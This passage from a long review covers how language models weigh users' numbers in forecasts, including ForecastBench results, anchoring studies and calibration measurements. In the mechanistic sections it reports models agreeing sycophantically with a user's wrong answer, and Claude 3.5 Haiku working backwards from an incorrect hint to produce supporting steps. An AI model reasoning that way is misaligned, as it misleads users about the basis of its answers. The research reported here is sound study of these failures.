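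The models revised more when they started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't show how far the models moved toward the median, so it is unclear whether they generally moved too little, moved too much, or moved the right amount on the wrong questions. The comparison with averaging also doesn't show whether the models' own forecasts added anything to the human median.

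When the human median fell inside a model's range, the model narrowed that range. On average, GPT-4's range shrank from 17.8 to 14.2 percentage points, and Claude 2's from 11.7 to 8.3. Narrowing the range is the right response to good evidence, but if a model did the same after seeing a budget based on the user's savings, it would become more confident for no reason.

Both models are long out of date, and 31 questions is a small sample. The prompt also included information about how reliable the crowd tends to be, which a user can rarely provide for a builder's quote.

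### A newer system with search and a market price

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether a much more capable system could improve on the market. The system can take up to ten steps to search the web and use other tools. It keeps structured notes of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Murphy ran it on 200 market questions and 200 dataset questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025, and used filters to remove web pages containing later information.

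Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which turns the average Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. On the market questions, the market price alone scored 81.5, and the full system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the price in its prompt, scored 83.8. The 2.3-point gain was not statistically significant. The system scored 0.1 points below the price in the October round and 5.1 points above it in November.

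On dataset questions, which have no market price, the system beat a simple forecast based on past frequencies by 4.5 points, a significant gain. Some of the gain came from statistical tools that Murphy built for those questions, including one that forecast French temperatures without using the language model.

Murphy also ran the system without the market price and found that including the price substantially improved results on market questions. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, recalibrating the forecasts afterward added about 1.5 points without the price and 0.7 with it, apparently because including the price had already corrected some of the miscalibration.

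A model that sees the price in its prompt can still make a worse forecast than the price. Murphy compared three models with and without the structured notes. All three could search the web and see the price.

| Model | Brier Index without notes | Brier Index with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

(The 84.2 differs from the full system's 83.8 because Murphy combined the repeated runs differently.) Without notes, all three models scored slightly below the 81.5 they would have got by copying the price, even though they had searched for more evidence. Murphy doesn't know exactly why the notes helped the two Gemini models, but with notes their forecasts on the same question also varied much less from run to run. Relying too little on a reliable number in the prompt can hurt a model's forecast as much as relying on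 it too heavily.

### How models compare with superforecasters and with the market

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench uses their median forecast as its human standard. In 2025 they still outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

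By July 2026, several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them and was the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

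"Indistinguishable" means only that the data are consistent with equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the contest in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

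The superforecasters had market prices too. Dominus quotes one who wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Both they and the models therefore started from a good number. To see how much they improved on it, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged, and compared this with other results on market questions as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
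|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

These scores adjust for question difficulty, and they change as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although their forecasts stayed the same. The 70.9 for copying here therefore isn't comparable to the 81.5 for the market price in Murphy's test.

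ForecastBench's own runs, which use basic prompts, scored about 16 points higher with the market price than without it, but still lower than an exact copy of the price would have. Without the price, they did little better than forecasting 50% every time.

Dominus also tested 527 entries one by one. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's scoring uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so even an entry that copied the prompt's price exactly would lose on average. Dominus's description of the 442 as losing to the price they were given is therefore not quite accurate. A fairer comparison uses the score of 70.9 in the table. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that, so most would have done at least as well by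 copying the price in the prompt.

### Scoring what a forecaster adds

If copying the market price can earn a good score, a contest might instead reward only what a forecaster adds to the market, for example by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that this leaves the ranking unchanged when everyone answers the same questions, because the market's score is then the same for everyone. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 model set-ups. When the set-ups were ranked by their difference from the market, 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts, including the winner, a version of GPT-4o.

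Dominus proposes that the leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the price exactly. This wouldn't change the ranking either, but readers could see which forecasters had improved on the price.

Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, proposes a different measure. It first fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, and then a second one that uses both the price and the forecaster's probability:

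added information = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone) ÷ number of forecasts

The log-likelihood is higher when a model gave more probability to what happened. A forecaster who copies the price adds nothing, even if the price is accurate. Even a useless forecast improves the fit by chance, by about 1 ÷ (2 × number of forecasts) on average, so the researchers subtract that amount.

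Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models added an average of 0.0012, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added 0.091 in the one round with published human forecasts. These scores mean that including a superforecaster's view typically raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for a model's view.

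This is compatible with the models' rapid improvement in the baseline competition. A model can become much more accurate by getting better at inferring information that the market price already reflects, and still add no information beyond the price once it is available.

The same study also bears on whether showing a model a number deprives the user of an independent opinion. In the July 2024 round, ForecastBench ran 46 set-ups both with and without the market price in the prompt. Seeing the price moved the forecasts of all 17 underlying models toward it and made them more accurate. The forecasts added almost no information to the price in either case, so these models had hardly any independent insight to lose. A model might have more to add on the price of a kitchen, because no market has already absorbed the public information about it.

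The human result comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. When the researchers scored both groups on those same questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain. The result for models averages hundreds of set-ups, most of them weaker than the leading systems. Systems from outside teams, which often search the web, added 0.0040 on average, though this small advantage depended heavily on one good round. The low average therefore doesn't show that a system like Cassi AI's adds nothing.

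The measure has drawbacks as a contest score as well. It is too noisy to rank individual forecasters, since a ranking based on half the questions barely predicts the ranking on the other half. It also doesn't penalize over-confident probabilities, because the statistical model rescales them. Vaticinus Research therefore recommends reporting it next to the Brier score, and only for groups.

### A market price has a record and a quote usually doesn't

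These results support moving a model's forecast a long way toward a market price, because anyone can check how accurate such prices have been over thousands of questions. When the user's number is a market price, its error in the weighting formula is known and usually small compared with the model's own. But the user seldom knows how accurate a builder's earlier quotes were, and a budget based on savings has no record to check because it isn't a forecast of the cost.

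A user can sometimes fill in part of the builder's missing track record by asking him for earlier quotes and the final bills. A few past jobs would give only a rough estimate of his typical error, but that could still show whether to give the quote most of the weight or very little.

Simple averaging also may not work as well with a user's quoted estimate as it did in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Giving two figures equal weight makes sense if their errors are about equally large. The tournament median combined many people's forecasts, and one builder's quote may be much less accurate.

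ForecastBench also can't show whether a model would treat the two kinds of number differently. The human forecasts in its prompts are generally good, so a model that correctly judges them reliable gets the same score as one that would copy any probability it saw. Organizers could tell these models apart by replacing some market prices with prices from unrelated questions. A model that weighs evidence should notice that many of the substitutes don't fit, while a model that copies would follow them. Until someone runs such a test, a high score on market questions is weak evidence that a model will handle a doubtful quote well.

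All of the questions so far have been yes/no, whereas a renovation forecast is an amount. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026. In these, forecasters state, for example, a figure that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Such questions would be closer to forecasting a kitchen's final bill, especially if some prompts included an estimate from a source with a poor record.

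## Studies of what happens inside the model

When a company publishes a model's parameters, researchers can record the numbers the model calculates between reading a prompt and answering it. They can also change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. This helps explain why a user's budget or estimate shifts some forecasts and not others, which is hard to learn from the answers alone.

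### How a prompt becomes a forecast

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the two models in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a score for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

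probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A number anywhere in the prompt can change the probability of every answer, because attention heads can carry information about that number to the final token. A budget can leave the forecast unaffected only if the model has learned in training to give such numbers little weight.

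Models don't always turn numbers into sensible probabilities, even when the arithmetic is simple. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gives the example of drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a 99.7% probability as the next word, when the correct figure is about 50%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model considers three forecasts for the kitchen, $26,000, $32,000 and $38,000, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If mentioning the $20,000 budget adds 1 to the score for $26,000, the probabilities become 48%, 35% and 17%, and the average forecast falls from $32,000 to $30,200. If the model had started with 95% on $32,000 and 2.5% on each of the others, the same change would have lowered the average by only about $250.

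The budget can have this effect before the model writes any digits. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that small statistical models, trained on a language model's internal activations, could predict the number the language model was about to give and how much its answers would vary.

### Confident models move less

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence predicts how far an irrelevant number will move it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in three versions each: a base model trained only to continue text, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a "distilled" version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. (The distilled Qwen model came from a variant specialized in mathematics.)

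They asked 50 factual questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died, and put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a high or low number before each one. Instead of letting the models write an answer, they calculated the probability of nine fixed answers. Confidence was the highest probability that any of the nine received without the slot-machine sentence. They measured the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between answers:

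share moved = ½ × sum over the nine answers of |probability with anchor − probability without|

Across all six models, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with about 4 percentage points less movement. Accuracy made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for confidence. They found the same pattern with 99 questions.

Arithmetic may explain some of this link. In the three-forecast example, the same change in one score moves 23% of the probability when the model is unsure and 4% when it is confident. An anchor can therefore shift a confident model's forecast less even if the model has not classified the anchor as irrelevant.

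Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training (tuning or distillation after initial training) strengthens the link. When they pooled the models, confidence had almost no effect in the base versions and a clear effect in the post-trained versions. The results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows the change in the share moved, in percentage points per standard deviation of confidence.

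| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −5.5 | −5.3 | −6.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.3 | −8.4 | −1.7 |

Qwen is the only model whose instruction-tuned version shows a much stronger link than its base version. The researchers note that the pooled result for base models may be weak because the two models' confidence scales don't match.

High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models, by 2 to 13 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in four. But not all of this movement was toward the anchor. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, low anchors shifted the average answer toward the anchor on only half of the questions, as chance would produce. The anchors were also at different distances from the truth. Gandhi died at 78, and the anchors for that question were 64 and 79, so the high one was a plausible answer.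 This is therefore weak evidence that a high quote would pull a forecast more than an equally distant low budget.

The link with confidence matters more for forecasts, because a good forecast of an uncertain cost spreads probability over many values. If the model starts from the $32,000 baseline, with its standard deviation of $6,000, and chooses among nine answers from $20,000 to $44,000 in steps of $3,000, it should give even the most likely answer only about 20%. A well-calibrated model would therefore look unsure on this measure and be more easily shifted by an irrelevant number than a model that wrongly put 90% on $32,000. Developers who reward a model only for keeping its forecast steady could make it over-confident.

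### Attributing the answer to parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo also worked with probabilities, but tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to them. He gave six small open models five questions similar to Tversky and Kahneman's, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations, with anchors of 10 and 65. He then repeated the questions with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart. He calculated the log-probability that the model would answer with each whole number from 0 to 100.

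With the original anchors, the typical model's average answer was about 7 points higher after 65 than after 10, which gives an anchoring index of 0.13. The difference was 20 points among Tversky and Kahneman's participants. Across the ten versions of the test, Gemma 2B's answers rose by 12 to 36 points, while the change in Llama 2 7B's ranged from −6 to +53.

To attribute the answer to the anchor, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. He ran the model with every combination of these parts and calculated the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure originally devised for voting power:

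Banzhaf value = average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor joins each of the 8 combinations of the other parts

He averaged this value over the possible answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. In Gemma 2B, the high anchor usually led to higher answers and also had a higher Banzhaf value. In other models, the two measures often disagreed. GPT-Neo 125M gave higher answers after the high anchor in all ten versions, but the anchor's Banzhaf value fell in eight of them. Falcon 1B's answers rose by 13 to 29 points, while the anchor's Banzhaf value rose in some versions and fell in others.

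These disagreements probably come from the averaging. If a high anchor makes answers around 60 more likely and answers around 10 less likely by the same factor, the average forecast rises but the changes in log-probability cancel out. The average Banzhaf value reflects whether the anchor makes numerical answers more likely overall, not whether it makes high ones more likely. The anchor was the only difference between the prompts, so the disagreements don't mean that something else moved the answers.

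This also makes Valencia-Clavijo's combined ranking hard to use. It places Phi-2 second and Falcon 1B fifth for sensitivity to anchors, although Phi-2's answers moved by only 2 to 12 points. A user choosing a model for forecasts would care how far the answers moved. Valencia-Clavijo also points out that attributing an answer to parts of a prompt doesn't identify the internal mechanism.

### The connections that carry an anchor

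In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman worked with Sarah Wiegreffe to look for that mechanism. They turned 100 questions into multiple-choice ones, with both anchors among the nine options, and tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt with a slot-machine number had a matching prompt with X's in place of the number. The researchers tracked the score of the correct option minus the score of the option that matched the anchor. A fall in this difference meant that the anchor option's score had risen relative to the correct option's.

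To find the parts responsible, the researchers could have restored internal values one at a time, as Huang and colleagues did, but this would take too long for every part of a large model. They used a shortcut called attribution patching instead:

estimated effect = change in the internal value between prompts × change in the score difference per unit of that value

They applied this to whole components, such as attention heads, and to the connections between components. To check the rankings, they kept the highest-ranked parts at their values without the anchor, set everything else to its values with the anchor, and measured how much of the original score difference returned. They repeated this with larger and larger sets of parts and combined the results into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means very few parts recover the whole difference.

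With the more refined version of the method, connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, components 0.60 to 0.71, and random sets of connections about 0.25 to 0.33. Connections probably do better because an attention head sends its output to many later components, and selecting the whole head includes all of those links when only some may matter for the anchor. The effect therefore seems to depend on a network of links more than on a few components devoted to anchoring.

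Much of that network was the same for high and low anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections appeared in both sets, and connections found with one anchor worked nearly as well for the other across the full range of set sizes. A remedy that blocks the effect of a low anchor might therefore also work against a high one, at least in the same model.

Transfer between the base and instruction-tuned versions was less reliable. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections identified in that model recovered 92% of the difference caused by a low anchor, but the top 5% identified in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Some other transfers worked well. Developers who remove anchoring from a base model would need to retest it after tuning. In this experiment, anchors also shifted more probability in the tuned models than in their base versions, although some of that shift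 was not toward the anchor.

The connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, so the early-layer effect that Huang and colleagues found in Llama may not apply to other families. The score difference is also a limited measure of anchoring. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, it correlated only weakly (0.18) with how far high anchors moved the average answer. It also requires a correct option, which doesn't exist yet when someone asks about a future bill.

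### Suppressing ten attention heads

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs"), tested whether weakening particular attention heads would make a model a better buyer. They used Qwen2.5 32B, which has 2,560 heads, and repeated the three conditions from Takenami and colleagues' 2025 bargaining experiments.

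For each attention head, they measured how much more attention went to the seller's opening price than to the buyer's own target price. They used 128 negotiations to choose the ten heads in which this preference shrank most when the prompt warned the buyer about the seller's tactic. They tuned the method on another 64 negotiations and tested it on the remaining 130. In the modified buyer, they reduced the output of those ten heads to 1% of its normal strength.

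The table shows how well the buyer did. A score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, 0 means it paid the most it was supposed to accept, and a negative score means it paid even more.

| Buyer | No special instructions | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten selected heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

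Suppressing the selected heads improved the score by 0.13 when the seller opened with a high price, while suppressing random heads had no effect. Suppressing the selected heads barely changed results on a test of general knowledge and a test of conversation and problem-solving.

Anchoring itself fell by less than 0.13 points, because the modified buyer also did slightly better against an ordinary seller. The high opening lowered the unmodified buyer's score by 0.46 points and the modified buyer's by 0.39, which is about 15% less. Scores varied so much between negotiations that this difference could be due to chance. Warning the unmodified buyer worked better than suppressing the heads without a warning.

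It is also unclear whether the method would improve a forecast. The researchers selected heads that favored the seller's price over the buyer's target, and a buyer should care about its target. In the kitchen example, that target corresponds to the user's budget. A model that paid less attention to the builder's quote and more to the budget might bargain better with the builder but could forecast the cost less accurately.

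### A stated answer and a bare challenge

The experiments with random numbers do not test sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies it in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using science questions that a model answered correctly without the user's input but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer.

In Llama, the user's answer started to affect the final token's list around layer 12, while the model's own answer appeared in that list only after layer 16. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had found that a user's opinion shifts a model's preference around layers 16 to 19. Chen and colleagues traced the signal that starts around layer 12 to a small set of attention heads. Switching these heads off removed most of the agreement with wrong answers and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave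 no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, or proposed it only after the model had answered. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten stayed the same, and several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This fits Tran's finding that naming an alternative moves a model toward it and that doubt alone makes its answers less stable. A follow-up that questions the forecast and mentions a builder's $45,000 figure could trigger both mechanisms.

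These studies didn't check whether the attention heads that carry a user's opinion also carry an irrelevant number. If they are different heads, switching off each set in turn could show how much of a budget's effect on the forecast comes from sycophancy and how much comes from anchoring.

### From small models to leading ones

The largest model in these anchoring and sycophancy experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Apart from the negotiations, the tasks were short questions with known answers, which the models had to answer without working through them first. Any account of how a budget affects a leading model's renovation forecast is therefore an inference from much simpler cases. Even among the small models, the details differ from one model family to another.

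In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that is now old. They gave it a math problem that was too hard for it and an incorrect hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps that led to it. The method captures only part of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and this example doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs. If it also occurs in renovation forecasts, a model could work backwards from the user's budget to the price of each item.

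## Measurements of over-confidence in model estimates

Someone who asks a model what a kitchen will cost can't look inside the model, so the range it gives with its forecast is their main guide to how wrong the forecast could be. Coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. A model is over-confident if its 90% ranges have coverage well below 90%.

### What a narrow range does

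The baseline forecast for the kitchen is $32,000, with a standard deviation of $6,000. The table compares the correct 90% range with three faulty ones, again using the $3,600 shift toward the $20,000 budget.

| Stated 90% range | Coverage | Chance that the bill is above the range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: $22,100 to $41,900 | 90% | 5% |
| Shifted: $18,500 to $38,300 | 84% | 15% |
| Half as wide: $27,100 to $36,900 | 59% | 21% |
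| Half as wide and shifted: $23,500 to $33,300 | 51% | 41% |

A narrow range does harm even if its center is right. A household that sets aside $36,900 thinks it has a 5% chance of running short, when the real chance is about one in five. Shifting the narrow range down as well doubles the chance of an overrun but lowers coverage by only eight points, because fewer bills then fall below the range.

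Over-confidence also makes a good quote look worse than it is. The builder's $45,000 quote is $3,100 above the correct range but $8,100 above the narrow one, so the user may wrongly conclude that the builder is overcharging. The model can also give the quote too little weight. If it uses a standard deviation of $3,000 for its own estimate instead of $6,000, the weighting formula gives a quote with a $9,000 error a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.31. The forecast then rises to $33,300, when it should rise to $36,000.

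### FermiEval

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, measured coverage with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). Only the order of magnitude counts, so the models gave their ranges as two whole-number powers of ten. The researchers used half of the questions to develop corrections and the other half for testing.

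They tested small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and three open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All were over-confident. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, including those from a second method explained below.

| Requested level | Coverage of the stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
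|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more certainty made almost no difference, so a user can't get a safe range from such a model by asking for a 99% range instead of a 90% one. The restriction to whole powers of ten doesn't explain the shortfall, since rounding a range outward should raise its coverage. Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key, which consists of rough estimates.

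For the second method, the researchers looked up the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to different powers of ten as the first token of its answer. They added the most likely answers to the range until their combined probability reached the requested level. The resulting ranges covered far more of the true answers, so the model's probabilities reflected uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. The method worked less well at the 90% level, where the researchers' scoring rule penalized the extra width more than it rewarded the better coverage. Users of a chat service normally can't see these probabilities.

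### The perception tunnel

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model infers a reasonable distribution of possible answers but uses only part of it each time it responds. They call this a perception tunnel. In their theory, the model takes a continuous slice containing a share β of the probability, at a random position, and reports the slice's percentiles as if it were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is right, it follows that

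coverage = β × requested level

If β were 0.65, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% for requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, close to GPT-4o mini's results. For the kitchen, a model using the lowest possible slice would give a 90% range of $20,900 to $33,800, while one using the highest would give $30,200 to $43,100.

Under the theory, a user can correct for over-confidence by asking for a 90% range many times in separate conversations, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this approaches the correct range for any β if their assumptions hold, but they don't report a test of it. Flat coverage is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that gave the same narrow range at every requested level would also produce it.

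The paper's appendix raises the related idea that a model may write out a single line of reasoning and then state a range as if its assumptions were certain. For example, it may treat stock cabinets as a given. Combining answers from several lines of reasoning would restore some of the missing uncertainty. A budget could weaken either remedy. If mentioning $20,000 makes the model assume stock cabinets or use the lower slice every time, asking again will keep producing low ranges.

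### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction widens a model's ranges by an amount calculated from past cases with known answers. Suppose a renovation company has the final bills for 19 kitchens and asks a model for a 90% range for each one. It then calculates a score for every kitchen:

score = the larger of (lower limit − bill) and (bill − upper limit)

The score is positive if the bill fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. The company sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and picks the 18th, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that score is $4,900, the company lowers the bottom of every new range by $4,900 and raises the top by the same amount. The narrow range of $27,100 to $36,900 becomes $22,200 to $41,800, almost the same as the correct one.

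The method works because a new kitchen's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the 19 old scores. In 18 of those positions it is no larger than the 18th smallest old score, so the widened range contains the bill at least 90% of the time. This holds however badly calibrated the model was, provided the new kitchen is drawn from the same population as the old ones and the company asks the model about it in the same way.

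On FermiEval, the correction brought every tested commercial model close to the requested coverage. To check that it hadn't simply made the ranges uselessly wide, the researchers used the Winkler score, where lower is better:

Winkler score = width of range + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the true answer

Here α is the share of answers allowed to fall outside the range at the requested confidence level, such as 0.1 for a 90% range. The distance is zero if the range contains the answer. The correction lowered the average score by 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

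The formula requires at least 9 past cases for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. A company may have that many, but a household renovating its kitchen doesn't. Even with enough cases, if the company's old requests didn't mention a budget and the new one does, a pull of 0.3 would again reduce coverage from 90% to 84%. Including similar budgets in the old requests would restore 90% coverage, but only by widening the range around the wrong center. The range would run from about $16,900 to $39,900, and more than nine in ten of the misses would be bills above it.

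In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found even lower coverage. They asked eleven models 400 questions about existing statistics on salaries, health and personality, and requested 95% ranges. The ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve coverage.

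The wording may partly explain this result. At least some of the questions asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually describes sampling error alone. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate was very uncertain. Conformal correction again brought coverage close to 95% in most groups, but only by making the ranges much wider. The paper reports an expansion of two to five times the original width, but its formula adds that amount on each side of the estimate, which implies an expansion of four to ten times.

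A model's estimate can be useful even when its range is poor. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that estimates from six leading models were about as informative as five samples from the real data. Knowing the bills for five similar kitchens would help a homeowner, but five bills are too few to justify a narrow range.

### Forecasts of real amounts

The questions in both studies already had answers. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 amounts that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One was the year's shortfall in the silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. The models could search a collection of older news articles before giving a 90% range.

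| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

If the errors were normal and the ranges correctly centered, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges would be about three quarters of the proper width and DeepSeek V3.2's a little over half. The kitchen range that is half the proper width is therefore close to what the weakest of these models would give. For a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the $3,600 shift would reduce coverage from 79% to 71%.

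Coverage fell when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most people who ask about a renovation don't name a level. Coverage was also lower for larger answers. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was above 100,000.

All the models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were less accurate. Unlike GPT-4o mini in FermiEval, they also widened their ranges when the researchers requested a higher confidence level, but not by enough. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made little difference to GPT-5.1's. This is more encouraging than the result from Hobor and colleagues, possibly because reasoning helps more when a model has background information.

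### Probabilities for yes/no events

For yes/no events, over-confidence means a model is right less often than its probabilities imply. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. All the questions closed after October 1, 2025, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
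|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | 67% | 79% | 31% |
| Qwen3 235B | 66% | 82% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 15% |

Nel's main calibration figures are much worse but unreliable. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in whichever answer it gave. Nel's scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek V3.2 answered "no" 204 times and gave 42 confidences below 50%, and the Qwen and Kimi models had similar mismatches. Claude Opus 4.5's confidences mostly matched its answers.

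This undermines two of the study's best-known conclusions: that GPT-5.2's extended reasoning made its calibration worse, and that every model except Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than always forecasting the base rate (the average rate of "yes" outcomes). The figures in the table don't depend in the same way on how the models read the request, and they still show over-confidence of 5 to 16 percentage points.

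A larger test in September 2026 found that some models beat the base rate, but not by much. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude and two Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without a search tool or the market price. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The smaller Qwen model did worse than the base rate, and the larger one did about the same.

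The researchers split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when a model separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. For Claude Opus, reliability was 0.012, resolution was 0.034 and uncertainty was 0.215. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so its probabilities were typically off by about 11 percentage points. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so this figure doesn't show whether the model was over-confident or under-confident.

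Some models are under-confident on some tasks. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. Each model's favorites won more often than its probabilities implied. But favorites also won more often than the betting odds implied, and the models' forecasts followed those odds closely, so forecasts copied from a good market would have looked just as under-confident in that tournament. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, gives clearer evidence of under-confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was under-confident on all four types of question and still had the best calibration of any model tested.

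### Newer models and better training

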